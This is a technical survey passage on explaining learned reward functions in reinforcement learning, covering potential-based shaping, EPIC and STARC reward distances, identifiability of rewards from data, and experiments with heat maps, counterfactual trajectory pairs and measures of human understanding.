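Suppose somebody explains the original, unshaped reward with an almost exact surrogate. It gives the correct reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but 0.01 instead of 0 for every other step. The discount is now γ = 0.999.

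Under this surrogate, an agent that never finishes earns 0.01 at every step, for a total of 0.01/(1 − 0.999) = 10. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns 0.01 + 0.999 × 1, or about 1. More generally, a policy with an expected return of J under the original reward has an expected return of 10 − 9J under the surrogate, so the surrogate reverses the ranking of all policies.

The usual fidelity measures would not reveal this. The table compares both changed functions with the original reward, counting the four steps equally.

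| Changed function | Mean squared error | Correlation with the original | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward, γ = 0.9 | 17.6 | −0.44 | Walk to the goal |
| Surrogate with the extra 0.01, γ = 0.999 | 0.000075 | 1 | Never finish |

The error is harmful because the episode ends at the goal. If the agent kept receiving the extra 0.01 per step after reaching the goal, every policy would gain the same 10 points. This would be potential shaping with Φ = −10 everywhere, since 0.999 × (−10) + 10 = 0.01. But the extra reward stops at the goal, where the potential would have to be 0, so an agent that finishes gives up all future bonuses. Any error above 1 − γ, here 0.001 per step, is enough to reverse the ranking. With γ = 0.9, the error of 0.01 would be harmless, because wandering would earn 0.1 and finishing 0.91.

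Designers have made similar mistakes in real reward functions. Klassen (2016), in slides on the 1999 paper, cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. More recently, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warned of the same problem in reward functions written by language models, where repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delay their end.

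### Faithfulness to values and to incentives

These examples require two standards of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to a reward function's values if it gives the right rewards for individual steps. It is faithful to the function's incentives if it ranks policies correctly in a stated environment with a stated discount. The original reward would explain the shaped reward's incentives perfectly but its values poorly. The surrogate with the extra 0.01 has nearly the right values but the wrong incentives.

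A programmer who finds an unexpected −4 in a training log needs an explanation of the values the reward function outputs. So does someone checking whether the function uses information it shouldn't, such as a patient's race. But for a developer deciding whether to train a robot on the function, the incentives matter more than the individual values, because the developer mainly needs to know which behaviour the function favours.

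*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a similar distinction for rewards learned from demonstrations. Comparing policies does not require the exact reward as long as the environment and discount stay fixed, but the exact reward matters for predictions about other environments or discounts and for interpreting the reward's structure.

The purpose also matters when the agent is a person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function that misstates a demonstrator's preferences is acceptable if it helps someone imitate the demonstrator, but not if they want to understand the demonstrator's motives.

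### The EPIC distance

Faithfulness to incentives needs a measure that ignores harmless differences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which compares two reward functions without training an agent. It first converts each function to a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

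E is an average over independently drawn actions A and states S and S′. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s and adding the discounted average reward for leaving s′ cancels the effect of any potential. The last term removes constant shifts.

If the three states in the line are equally likely, the original and shaped rewards both have a standard form of −0.23 for the step from 1 to 2 and 0.47 for the step from 2 to 3. The calculation includes impossible steps, such as a jump from 1 to 3, for which the original reward would be 1.

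The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A distance of 0 means the standard forms agree up to a positive scale, and 1 means they are exact opposites. Unrelated functions score about 0.7.

Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a simulated maze where an agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward functions with four algorithms and added a reward function of their own, Mirage, which gives a larger reward at a remote spot than at the goal. They trained new agents on each function and measured the true return, where values closer to zero are better.

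| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return | True return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
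| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separated the useful functions from the others, even for the altered maze. But Mirage's distance of 0.40 depended on a coverage distribution that mixed random movement with an expert's routes. The distance was 0.017 with random movement alone and below 0.001 with the expert's routes alone, because neither reached the remote spot often. Like a fidelity score, the distance can't reflect differences in situations the evaluator left out.

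Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret, which is how much true reward an agent loses by following the policy that is best for the other function:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖r‖₂ × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ)

Here ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the true rewards, and K is larger when the best policies often take steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. The limit goes to zero with the distance, but it can be very loose when γ is close to 1. For the surrogate with the extra 0.01, the EPIC distance is only about 0.007 when all pairs of states count equally, yet the limit allows a regret of more than 50 in a task where no policy can earn more than 1. Someone who checked the EPIC distance could therefore still have trusted this surrogate.

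### Distances that take the environment into account

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike those in their training data, where the values may be inaccurate. Their alternative, DARD, uses information about where actions lead. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the available data include few of the possible steps.

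*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment. The distances are unaffected by potential shaping, positive scaling, or moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average reward the same. Moving reward this way doesn't change any policy's expected return.

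One of their standard forms is

c(r)(s, a, s′) = E[r(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where E averages over the outcomes of the action, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy. Any policy will do. For the line of states, take the policy that always waits in state 1 and steps back from state 2. The original reward has the standard form 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else.

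| Step | Shaped reward | Its standard form | Surrogate with the extra 0.01 | Its standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 back to 1 | −5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 (the goal) | −4 | 1 | 1 | −9 |

The shaped reward has the same standard form as the original. The surrogate's standard form is the original's multiplied by −9, so the two are opposites once scaled to the same size. The distance now matches the behaviour, since it is zero for the shaped reward and as large as possible for the surrogate.

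Skalse and colleagues prove that their STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives neither bound for this measure of regret. In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that uses the standard form above.

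Distance estimates are less accurate in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. They attribute the error to sampling noise. The copy still had the smallest estimated distance from the original, followed by a function with a second target (1.26), a random function (1.38) and the negative of the original (1.71). Evaluators can use such estimates to rank explanations, but should not treat them as absolute amounts of error.

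The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for datasets with known true rewards, but developers usually don't know the true rewards outside benchmarks. Testing an explanation doesn't require them, because the explanation only has to match the learned reward function, which the developer can run on any step. For a surrogate, the evaluator could therefore report a STARC distance next to the usual fidelity score. The result would show whether the explanation describes the learned incentives, but not whether those incentives are right.

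### What the training data leave undetermined

Learned reward functions often contain arbitrary numbers because the training data do not determine them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. "Noisy" choices in the table follow the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which people choose more consistently when the difference in reward is larger.

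| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes random mistakes, but fewer costly ones | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy choices between complete episodes | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential |
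| Noisy choices between stretches of behaviour of any length | Nothing about steps that can occur |
| Perfectly consistent choices between such stretches | At least the scale of the rewards |

None of these sources determines the reward for impossible steps. Noisy choices are more informative than consistent ones, but only if people make mistakes in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. If people prefer one option 73% of the time, the formula implies a reward difference of 1, whereas consistent choices show only which option is better.

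More demonstrations do not remove the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general states and actions. One developer could therefore learn the original reward for the line of states while another, using the same demonstrations, learned the shaped reward. An accurate explanation of the values would give the goal's reward as 1 for the first developer and −4 for the second, though the data do not favor either number.

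Some of what remains undetermined can still matter. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) recovers an expert's ranking of actions within each state, but not how good one state is compared with another. Adding the same bonus to every action in a state preserves this ranking, but it is not generally potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to both steps out of state 2 would make returning to that state forever worth about 4.7, while finishing would earn 1.8.

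Ambiguity in a reward function can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Suppose an action lands a robot on one of two squares with equal probability, and demonstrations establish only that the average reward is 1. The data fit a reward of 1 on both squares, but also −98 on the first and 100 on the second. In a building where the action always leads to the first square, one function rewards the action and the other heavily penalises it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for this kind of ambiguity, the data place essentially no constraint on the reward for actions whose outcomes have changed. An explanation of incentives therefore needs to name the environment it applies to, and a developer who plans to use the reward elsewhere needs to test it there.

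### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

If many reward functions create the same incentives, an explanation can show the one that is easiest to read. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposed this after Michaud, Gleave and Russell had tried standard heat maps on learned rewards. Its method searches over potentials to find the shaped version of the learned reward that scores best on a proxy for being easy to understand. A small neural network can represent the potential, and the search needs only the learned function's outputs.

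They used two kinds of cost:

- **Sparsity:** the average of |r′|, which favours functions that give no reward for most steps.
- **Smoothness:** the average of |r′ₜ − r′ₜ₊₁|, the difference between the rewards for consecutive steps, which favours gradual changes.

Each cost function also had a version that replaced the absolute value |x| with log(1 + |x|). Jenner and Gleave consider a low cost on any of these sufficient but not necessary for a function to be readable, so they suggest showing users the best function for each cost.

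The method worked well on rewards that were complicated only because of shaping. In a 10-by-10 grid, the original reward was 1 at a goal in one corner and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave shaped it with potentials based on the distance to the goal and with random potentials. The search recovered functions close to the original in each case. It also recovered something close to a reward for following a diagonal path, even though that reward was not sparse.

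Learned rewards were harder to simplify. The researchers trained reward functions for the same grids on artificial preferences and demonstrations. After the search, the functions learned from preferences still looked very noisy, though the goal tended to be slightly more visible. Those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. The search worked better on mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. It produced noticeably simpler reward curves, but noise remained.

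When Jenner and Gleave applied the search to disguised versions of the true reward, it removed most or all of the shaping. They therefore argue that the noise left in the learned reward functions is probably real error. A developer could use the method to separate harmless shaping from differences that might change behaviour. But the search may also have failed to find a better potential, so a noisy result does not prove that the incentives are wrong.

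Which equivalent function is simplest also depends on the cost function and on which steps it counts. For the line of states with γ = 0.9, if the four steps count equally, the sparsity cost is 3.4 for the shaped reward and 0.25 for the original. The search would select a third equivalent function, with a cost of 0.07, that gives 0 for each step towards the goal, −0.09 for waiting and −0.19 for stepping back. This function represents the incentives correctly, but it presents the task as avoiding delays and gives no reward for reaching the goal.

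### Equivalent rewards can train differently

Jenner and Gleave raise an objection to their own method. Potential shaping preserves the best policy but can make it easier or harder to find. A real training run may stop before the agent finds that policy, so an agent trained on the learned function might behave differently from one trained on the simplified function in the explanation.

In the line of states, an agent that learns from the original reward gets no feedback until it happens to reach the goal. With the penalties of −0.09 and −0.19, it gets feedback as soon as it wastes a step. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the effect by proving that, for several learning algorithms, shaping is the same as giving the agent different initial estimates of how good each action is. Shaping therefore helps when those estimates are good, but the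 agent has to correct them when they are bad. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses potentials from a model that judges images, and notes that even partly incorrect ones can speed up learning.

Designers can also consider readability from the start. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a method that balances sparse rewards, which are easier to interpret, against informative ones, which help the agent learn.

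*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise reward functions for simulated robots. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best function and the reference reward for the task. The functions were much closer to the reference than random ones were, but closeness did not predict how well the trained robots scored. The correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

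In Gleave and colleagues' maze, by contrast, low distances went with high returns. Differences between the experiments may explain this. Distances in the maze ranged from 0.03 to 0.89, while the averages for the robot tasks were between about 0.2 and 0.45, too far from zero to guarantee similar behaviour. The robot study also sampled steps only from competent policies, which can hide faults like Mirage's. A developer who wants to predict the result of a particular training run therefore needs the function's actual values as well as its incentives, and will probably have to train an agent to be sure.

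## Testing explanations of learned rewards in games and simulations

If an agent trained on a learned reward function behaves badly, the reward function may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to find a good policy for it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give this ambiguity as a reason to examine the reward function directly. They add that a goal can be simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a visitor who can't predict any of a local driver's turns can still predict that the car will reach the airport.

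*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) lists two earlier attempts to explain a finished reward function, besides Jenner and Gleave's search for a simpler equivalent reward. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos ranked features, and Michaud and colleagues altered inputs.

### When local and global rankings agree

In *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes*, Russell and Santos (2019) fitted decision trees to a reward function and ranked its features in two ways. As Michaud and colleagues describe the method, Gini importance gave a global ranking across all states, and LIME gave a local ranking for a single state. Gini importance adds up how much each split on a feature reduces the spread of values within the tree's branches. Russell and Santos claim that if the two rankings correlate well, people can trust the features as explanations of the reward function.

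Agreement between the two rankings is good evidence only if they are unlikely to share a mistake, and the tree can introduce one into both. Michaud and colleagues describe a learned reward for driving that goes wrong because a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose the learned function gives a reward of 1 when the light is on and ignores the brake. In the recordings, the light and the brake always match, so a tree can reproduce every reward by splitting on the brake. Gini importance then ranks the brake first and the light last, and LIME does the same when applied to the tree, so the rankings agree perfectly even though both are wrong about the reward function.

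The check works better if LIME explains the reward function itself. LIME's altered copies would include states with the light on and the brake off, so it would rank the light first. This ranking would differ from the tree's, exposing the mistake.

Local and global explanations can also agree because of how the global one is computed. *CDT* (2020), which uses decision trees to explain reinforcement learning, suggests averaging local explanations to get a global one. The two rankings will then tend to match whether or not the local explanations are right.

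Both rankings can even be correct about the rewards and still mislead people about behaviour. In the earlier line of three states, the shaped reward for each step is exactly

−5 × (leaves state 2) + 4.5 × (enters state 2) + 1 × (reaches the goal)

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the step and 0 otherwise. The table gives the local weights, which are the same at every step, and the global importance in a tree fitted to the four possible steps.

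| Feature of the step | Local weight, shaped reward | Global importance, shaped reward | Global importance, original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves state 2 | −5 | 81% | 0% |
| Enters state 2 | 4.5 | 18% | 0% |
| Reaches the goal | 1 | 1% | 100% |

The local and global rankings of the shaped reward agree, and both put the goal last. But as before, an agent trained on this reward with the intended discount walks straight to the goal.

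Local and global explanations can also disagree when both are correct. A penalty for running a red light matters a great deal at a red light and hardly anywhere else, so correct local and global rankings should differ there. Russell and Santos's check therefore tests whether explanations agree, not whether they are faithful.

A developer can avoid the gap between the tree and the reward function by using the tree as the reward function. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) trains such trees directly on people's preferences between stretches of behaviour. It reports that the trees can help reveal misaligned rewards, and that agents trained on them often perform about as well as agents trained on neural-network rewards. A reader can then work out the exact reward for every state from the tree, but could still misjudge the incentives,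 as with the shaped reward above.

### A reward function that checked for a visible goal

Michaud and colleagues interpreted neural-network rewards without first fitting a simpler model. They used gradient maps for small grids and occlusion for video games, then made inputs by hand to test the ideas these methods suggested. They also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and two other methods, which performed poorly on these rewards.

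They made the learning problem easy by training each network to predict the true reward on steps taken by an expert agent, rather than using human preferences. Any faults they found were therefore not due to noisy or biased human data.

In the first environment, an agent moves around a grid with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. The network receives two images of the grid, each 11 by 11 pixels, one from before the step and one from after it. To calculate the reward as the environment does, the network needs the first image to locate the goal and the second to determine whether the agent is now there.

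The gradients were much larger for the second image than for the first, so the network could not be using the intended rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it used a shortcut, giving 0 if a goal block is visible after the step and 1 if none is. This works in the training data because the agent hides the only goal block by standing on it. They tested the guess with three altered inputs.

| Altered input | True reward | Learned reward |
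|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent reaching one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, with the agent reaching one | 1 | Negative |

The first two results fit the guessed rule, but the third does not, because that rule never gives a negative number. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network gives negative reward for visible goal blocks, which offsets a positive reward it would otherwise give. The heat map alone could not have led to this correction, because it showed which image mattered but not how the network used it.

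This experiment tested whether explanations were faithful to the reward function's values. The final explanation passed because it predicted the direction of the reward on inputs unlike any in the training data. The experiment also gives some hope that people can find unknown shortcuts, which participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study often missed. Nobody had planted this shortcut, and the researchers were surprised to find it. However, they understood the environment's code, and they did not measure how often a heat map leads to a wrong guess.

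### Why the wrong reward still worked

Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners and trained new agents on the old learned reward. Its outputs were now badly wrong, at about 0 instead of 1 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for other steps. Yet these agents earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

This is because reaching a goal was still better than anything else. Suppose the learned reward is 0 at a goal and −0.05 elsewhere. If the episode ends at the goal, an agent that arrives on its tenth step loses 0.45 in total, while one that wanders for 100 steps loses 5. If the episode continues, an agent that stays on the goal stops losing reward. Either way, the best plan is to reach a goal quickly.

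A different change to the grid would make the same reward function fail. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would encourage the agent to touch the object, because no goal would be visible afterwards, but the agent would earn a true return of 0.

Heat maps show which parts of the input change the reward, but they cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Michaud and colleagues point out that such methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by a large positive number greatly changes the outputs but does not change the best policy. The policy can change substantially, however, if the rewards of the best and second-best states are swapped, even though the outputs may hardly change.

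Replacing any reward function R with 0.99R + 0.01, as in the earlier surrogate, shrinks every gradient and every change in reward under occlusion by 1%, so the heat map keeps the same pattern. But in the line of states with γ = 0.999, this replacement reverses the ranking of all policies. Two reward functions can therefore encourage opposite behaviour even when their heat maps have the same pattern.

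Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. The term is misleading if it implies that a map without surprises is reassuring, since a small bonus for every step would not show up. The researchers do warn that their methods may miss problems and give engineers a false sense of security, and they suggest that new methods could build on measures such as the EPIC distance.

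### The score display

The video games were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break blocks, and Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The true reward was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. For the occlusion maps, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time.

In Breakout, the most important region was usually around the ball, which makes sense because a point depends on the ball hitting a block. In Seaquest, it was the score display, because the game updates the score on the same step as the reward and the network only has to detect that the digits have changed. Breakout updates its score one step later, too late to help predict the reward.

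To check this, they removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward functions. The Breakout reward stayed correct, while the Seaquest reward became much noisier. They recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on these games, since real tasks rarely display a score.

They also trained agents on each reward, with and without the score on screen. The table gives the true return.

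| Game | Agent trained on the true reward | Agent trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The heat maps correctly predicted which reward function would change when the score was hidden, but not which agent's return would fall more. Without the score, the return of agents trained on the learned reward fell by 37% in Breakout, where the function's outputs had not changed, and by 24% in Seaquest, where they had. The returns of agents trained on the true reward also fell, so the change to the screen or chance differences between training runs may account for part of these drops. The table doesn't give a range for each number, so it can't support a finer comparison.

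### Pairs of trajectories

Inputs made by hand take time to create, and some could never occur. For example, an agent in the first grid would never see a screen without a goal before it had reached a goal. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) generate comparisons automatically from actions the agent could take.

Each explanation is a pair of short trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. Both start in the same state, but the agent then acts differently, and the user sees the average reward per step for each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets +4, while one that swerves towards the other lane gets +2. A user might infer that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, but would need more pairs to find out which.

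Explanations that use trajectories can cover plans that take several steps, but averages over short trajectories are still sensitive to shaping. In the line of states, waiting in state 1 for one step and moving from state 1 to state 2 both get 0 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, waiting still gets 0 but moving gets 4.5, although the two reward functions create the same incentives. Longer trajectories would reduce this effect, since most of the added amounts cancel and the average spreads the rest over more steps.

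### Six criteria for a good pair

A trajectory has many possible alternatives, so Wehner and colleagues needed a way to choose one. They found nine criteria for counterfactual explanations in earlier research. They considered their method to satisfy three of these automatically (causality, resource and actionability) and computed scores for the other six.

| Criterion | Aim | How they compute it |
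|---|---|---|
| Validity | The output should change | Absolute difference between the two average rewards; higher is better |
| Proximity | The alternative should resemble the original | Distance between the trajectories; lower is better |
| Diversity | Each pair should add something new | Difference from earlier pairs in length, starting time and whether the alternative earns more or less; higher is better |
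| State importance | The pair should start where the choice matters | How strongly the policy favours some actions in the starting state; higher is better |
| Realisticness | The alternative should be likely to happen | Average reward of the alternative minus that of the original; higher is better |
| Sparsity | The reader should have little to compare | Combined length of the two trajectories; lower is better |

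Wehner and colleagues trace validity, proximity, realisticness and sparsity partly to Gajcin and Dusparic's 2022 review of counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning. Diversity and state importance come from research by Huang and colleagues and by Frost and colleagues on showing people how robots and other agents behave.

Gajcin and Dusparic sought to explain an agent's choices. As Wehner and colleagues summarise their account, a counterfactual may change the features of a situation, events, or the agent's goals, objectives or expectations, and so produce a different action, plan or policy. Explaining a reward function requires a narrower comparison, in which the agent's behaviour changes but the reward function stays fixed, because the reward function is what the user wants to understand. A counterfactual is then valid if it leads to a different reward, rather than a different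 decision.

Wehner and colleagues also measure sparsity by the length of the trajectories, although the term originally meant changing few features. As a result, two long trajectories that differ in a single action score worse than two short ones that differ in every respect.

Some of the other formulas also only loosely measure what they are meant to. For proximity, the distance between two moments is 1.5 for each square between the agent's positions, plus 0.5 if the actions differ, plus a term for differences in the other objects. The program matches each moment with the nearest one in the other trajectory, averages these distances for each trajectory, and takes the larger average. This method ignores order, so walking a route backwards counts as similar to walking it forwards. The researchers chose the weights by comparing the results with their own sense of similarity.

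For state importance, Wehner and colleagues describe the score as negative entropy, but the formula they print,

−Σ π(a) log π(a)

is ordinary entropy. Here π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a. With four actions, the formula gives 1.39 if they are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Maximising it would select the states where the policy is least decided, the opposite of the stated aim. If the software follows the printed formula, the results for this criterion are about undecided states.

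Realisticness is judged by reward, with a high reward taken as a sign that a trained agent would behave that way. This often conflicts with validity when the alternative is worse than the original. For the swerving car, the difference of 2 counts for the pair on validity but against it on realisticness. Yet a user may need a pair that shows what the reward function penalises.

### The search and the stand-in reader

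Wehner and colleagues rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and add the six scores with adjustable weights to get a quality value. They compare three ways of generating pairs:

- **Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimisation (MCTO)** searches a tree of possible action sequences from every state in the original trajectory. In each round, it picks a promising branch, adds an action, completes the sequence at random, and uses the resulting quality value to update its estimates. After ten rounds it commits to the action with the best estimate and continues from there. It finally returns the best pair from all the starting states.
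- **Deviate and Continue (DaC)** makes the agent depart from the original trajectory for three steps, then follows the policy until a random stopping point. It does this from every state and returns the best pair.
- **Random generation** picks a starting state and all the actions at random.

The test environment is a grid representing a burning building, where an agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people and use a fire extinguisher. The true reward is 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step using the extinguisher. The researchers trained an expert on this reward and recorded 1,000 of its runs. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward function from the recordings, and the explanations describe this learned function.

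A neural network took the place of the human reader. For each trajectory, it received 46 researcher-defined features, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the nearest person. It learned from 800 pairs of trajectories to predict the average reward of each trajectory (the single task) and the difference in average reward between the two (the contrastive task). The researchers then measured the correlation between its predictions and the learned rewards on new pairs. This simulatability test is the only part of the study that tests understanding, since the six criteria only guide the choice of explanations.

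### What the reader learned

The exact correlations in the last two rows of the table come from Wehner's (2023) thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, on which the paper is based. They were computed on a test set that mixes pairs from all three generators.

| | MCTO | DaC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
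| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Correlation, single task | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Correlation, contrastive task | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The quality values show only that the searches did what the researchers designed them to do. With six criteria and random weights averaging 0.5, the highest conceivable average is about 3, though conflicts between the criteria make it unattainable. The correlations are better evidence, since they show that the network learned more from pairs chosen by either search than from random pairs, and that what it learned carried over to pairs from other generators. But even a correlation of 0.60 leaves 64% of the variance in the rewards unexplained.

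The network's correlations were 0.95 or higher for all three generators when it was tested on new pairs from the same generator as its training data. They fell to 0.60 or less on mixed pairs, which suggests that the network had mostly learned how the reward function behaves in the kinds of situation it was trained on. A test that used only one generator would have made even random explanations look almost perfect.

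Wehner and colleagues chose correlation because it ignores added constants and positive scaling. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the incentives in this environment, because every run lasts 75 steps. But correlation is still sensitive to reward shaping, so a reader who understood the incentives perfectly could score badly. The study therefore tests whether explanations convey the reward function's values, as Michaud and colleagues' experiments did.

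### Which criteria helped

To find out which criteria made explanations informative, Wehner and colleagues drew 30 random sets of weights for the criteria, generated 1,000 pairs with each set, and trained new networks on the pairs. They then correlated each criterion's weight with the networks' success.

Validity had the strongest correlation on both tasks. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance had moderate correlations, while sparsity had almost no correlation or a slightly negative one. The researchers suggest that a network may learn more from larger differences in reward. However, the most informative set of weights gave sparsity a high weight of 0.85, close to the 0.98 for validity and proximity. They say this may be due to chance, since they tried only 30 sets. With 30 sets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the order of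 the middle four criteria is uncertain.

A criterion's weight is also an imperfect measure of its influence. Validity conflicts with proximity, diversity and sparsity, because trajectories that are longer and less alike can differ more in reward. In a separate test with DaC and random weights, the chosen pair ranked, on average, above 80% of the candidates on validity but only 37% on diversity. After rescaling, most diversity scores were clustered near 0, so even a large weight on diversity rarely changed the choice.

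The results also depended on the reader. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a linear regression, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and DaC's explanations became more informative than MCTO's on both tasks. For pairs from MCTO, realisticness replaced validity as the most useful criterion. Wehner and colleagues consider the linear results weak evidence because the linear reader did badly with every generator.

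### One reward function, one building and no people

Wehner and colleagues tested one learned reward function in one small environment. They describe the function as noisy, often giving different rewards in situations that look alike. A smoother function might be easier to explain. Explaining one in a larger environment might be harder, because the same number of pairs would cover less of the environment. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which a developer may not have for a robot or a car.

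All three generators in the experiment produce pairs, so the results can't show whether readers learn more from a contrasting pair than from two unrelated trajectories with their rewards. The researchers also didn't test whether the explanations expose faults in the learned reward function. They knew the true reward, so they could have checked whether readers could tell where the learned function differs from it, for instance by undervaluing the fire extinguisher. A reader can predict most rewards well and still miss an error that would change the agent's behaviour.

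People might also learn differently from the network. At one minute per pair, studying 800 pairs would take a person more than 13 hours. A person might notice something in the building that none of the 46 features records. The weak result for sparsity is especially unlikely to carry over to people, as Wehner and colleagues acknowledge, because a person can follow only a few features at once, while a network can compare dozens.

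## Whether people understand a reward function after an explanation

Someone who understands a reward function might be able to name its features and weights, say which of two behaviours it favours, or act in ways that earn high reward. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, so an experiment's result depends on which one it tests.

### Four measures of understanding

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider a person who is teaching a robot a task. The person can teach more efficiently by knowing what the robot has learned so far. To test whether an explanation provides this knowledge, they propose four measures for reward functions that are weighted sums of features:

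- **Free response:** people describe how the robot makes decisions, and researchers code the answers as a list of features and comparisons between their weights.
- **Feature selection:** people pick the relevant features from a list that also contains irrelevant ones, and give each a weight.
- **Preference questions:** people see several trajectories and pick the best one under the reward function.
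- **Best demonstration:** people do the task themselves, as well as they can under the reward function.

The first two measures use the same formula:

feature score = |K_H ∩ K_R| / |K_H ∪ K_R|

K_R contains the reward function's features and every true comparison of the form "A has a larger weight than B". K_H contains the features and comparisons in the person's answer. The score is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The preference score is the share of questions answered correctly:

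preference score = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|

Here q_R is the set of correct answers and q_H is the set of the person's answers. The last measure compares the return R of the person's demonstration, ξ_H, with that of the best possible one, ξ*:

demonstration score = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)] / R(ξ*)

Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 3 for each puddle it crosses and 1 for each minute it takes. It can take a short route with one puddle in 4 minutes, for a return of 3, or a dry route in 6 minutes, for a return of 4.

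After an explanation, Ana can name all three features and put their weights in the right order, but she thinks the penalty for a puddle is only 1.5 points, so she chooses the short route. Ben has learned only that the robot avoids puddles, and he chooses the dry route. Ana's feature score is 6/6, or 1, and Ben's is 1/6, or 0.17. But only Ben answers a preference question about these two routes correctly.

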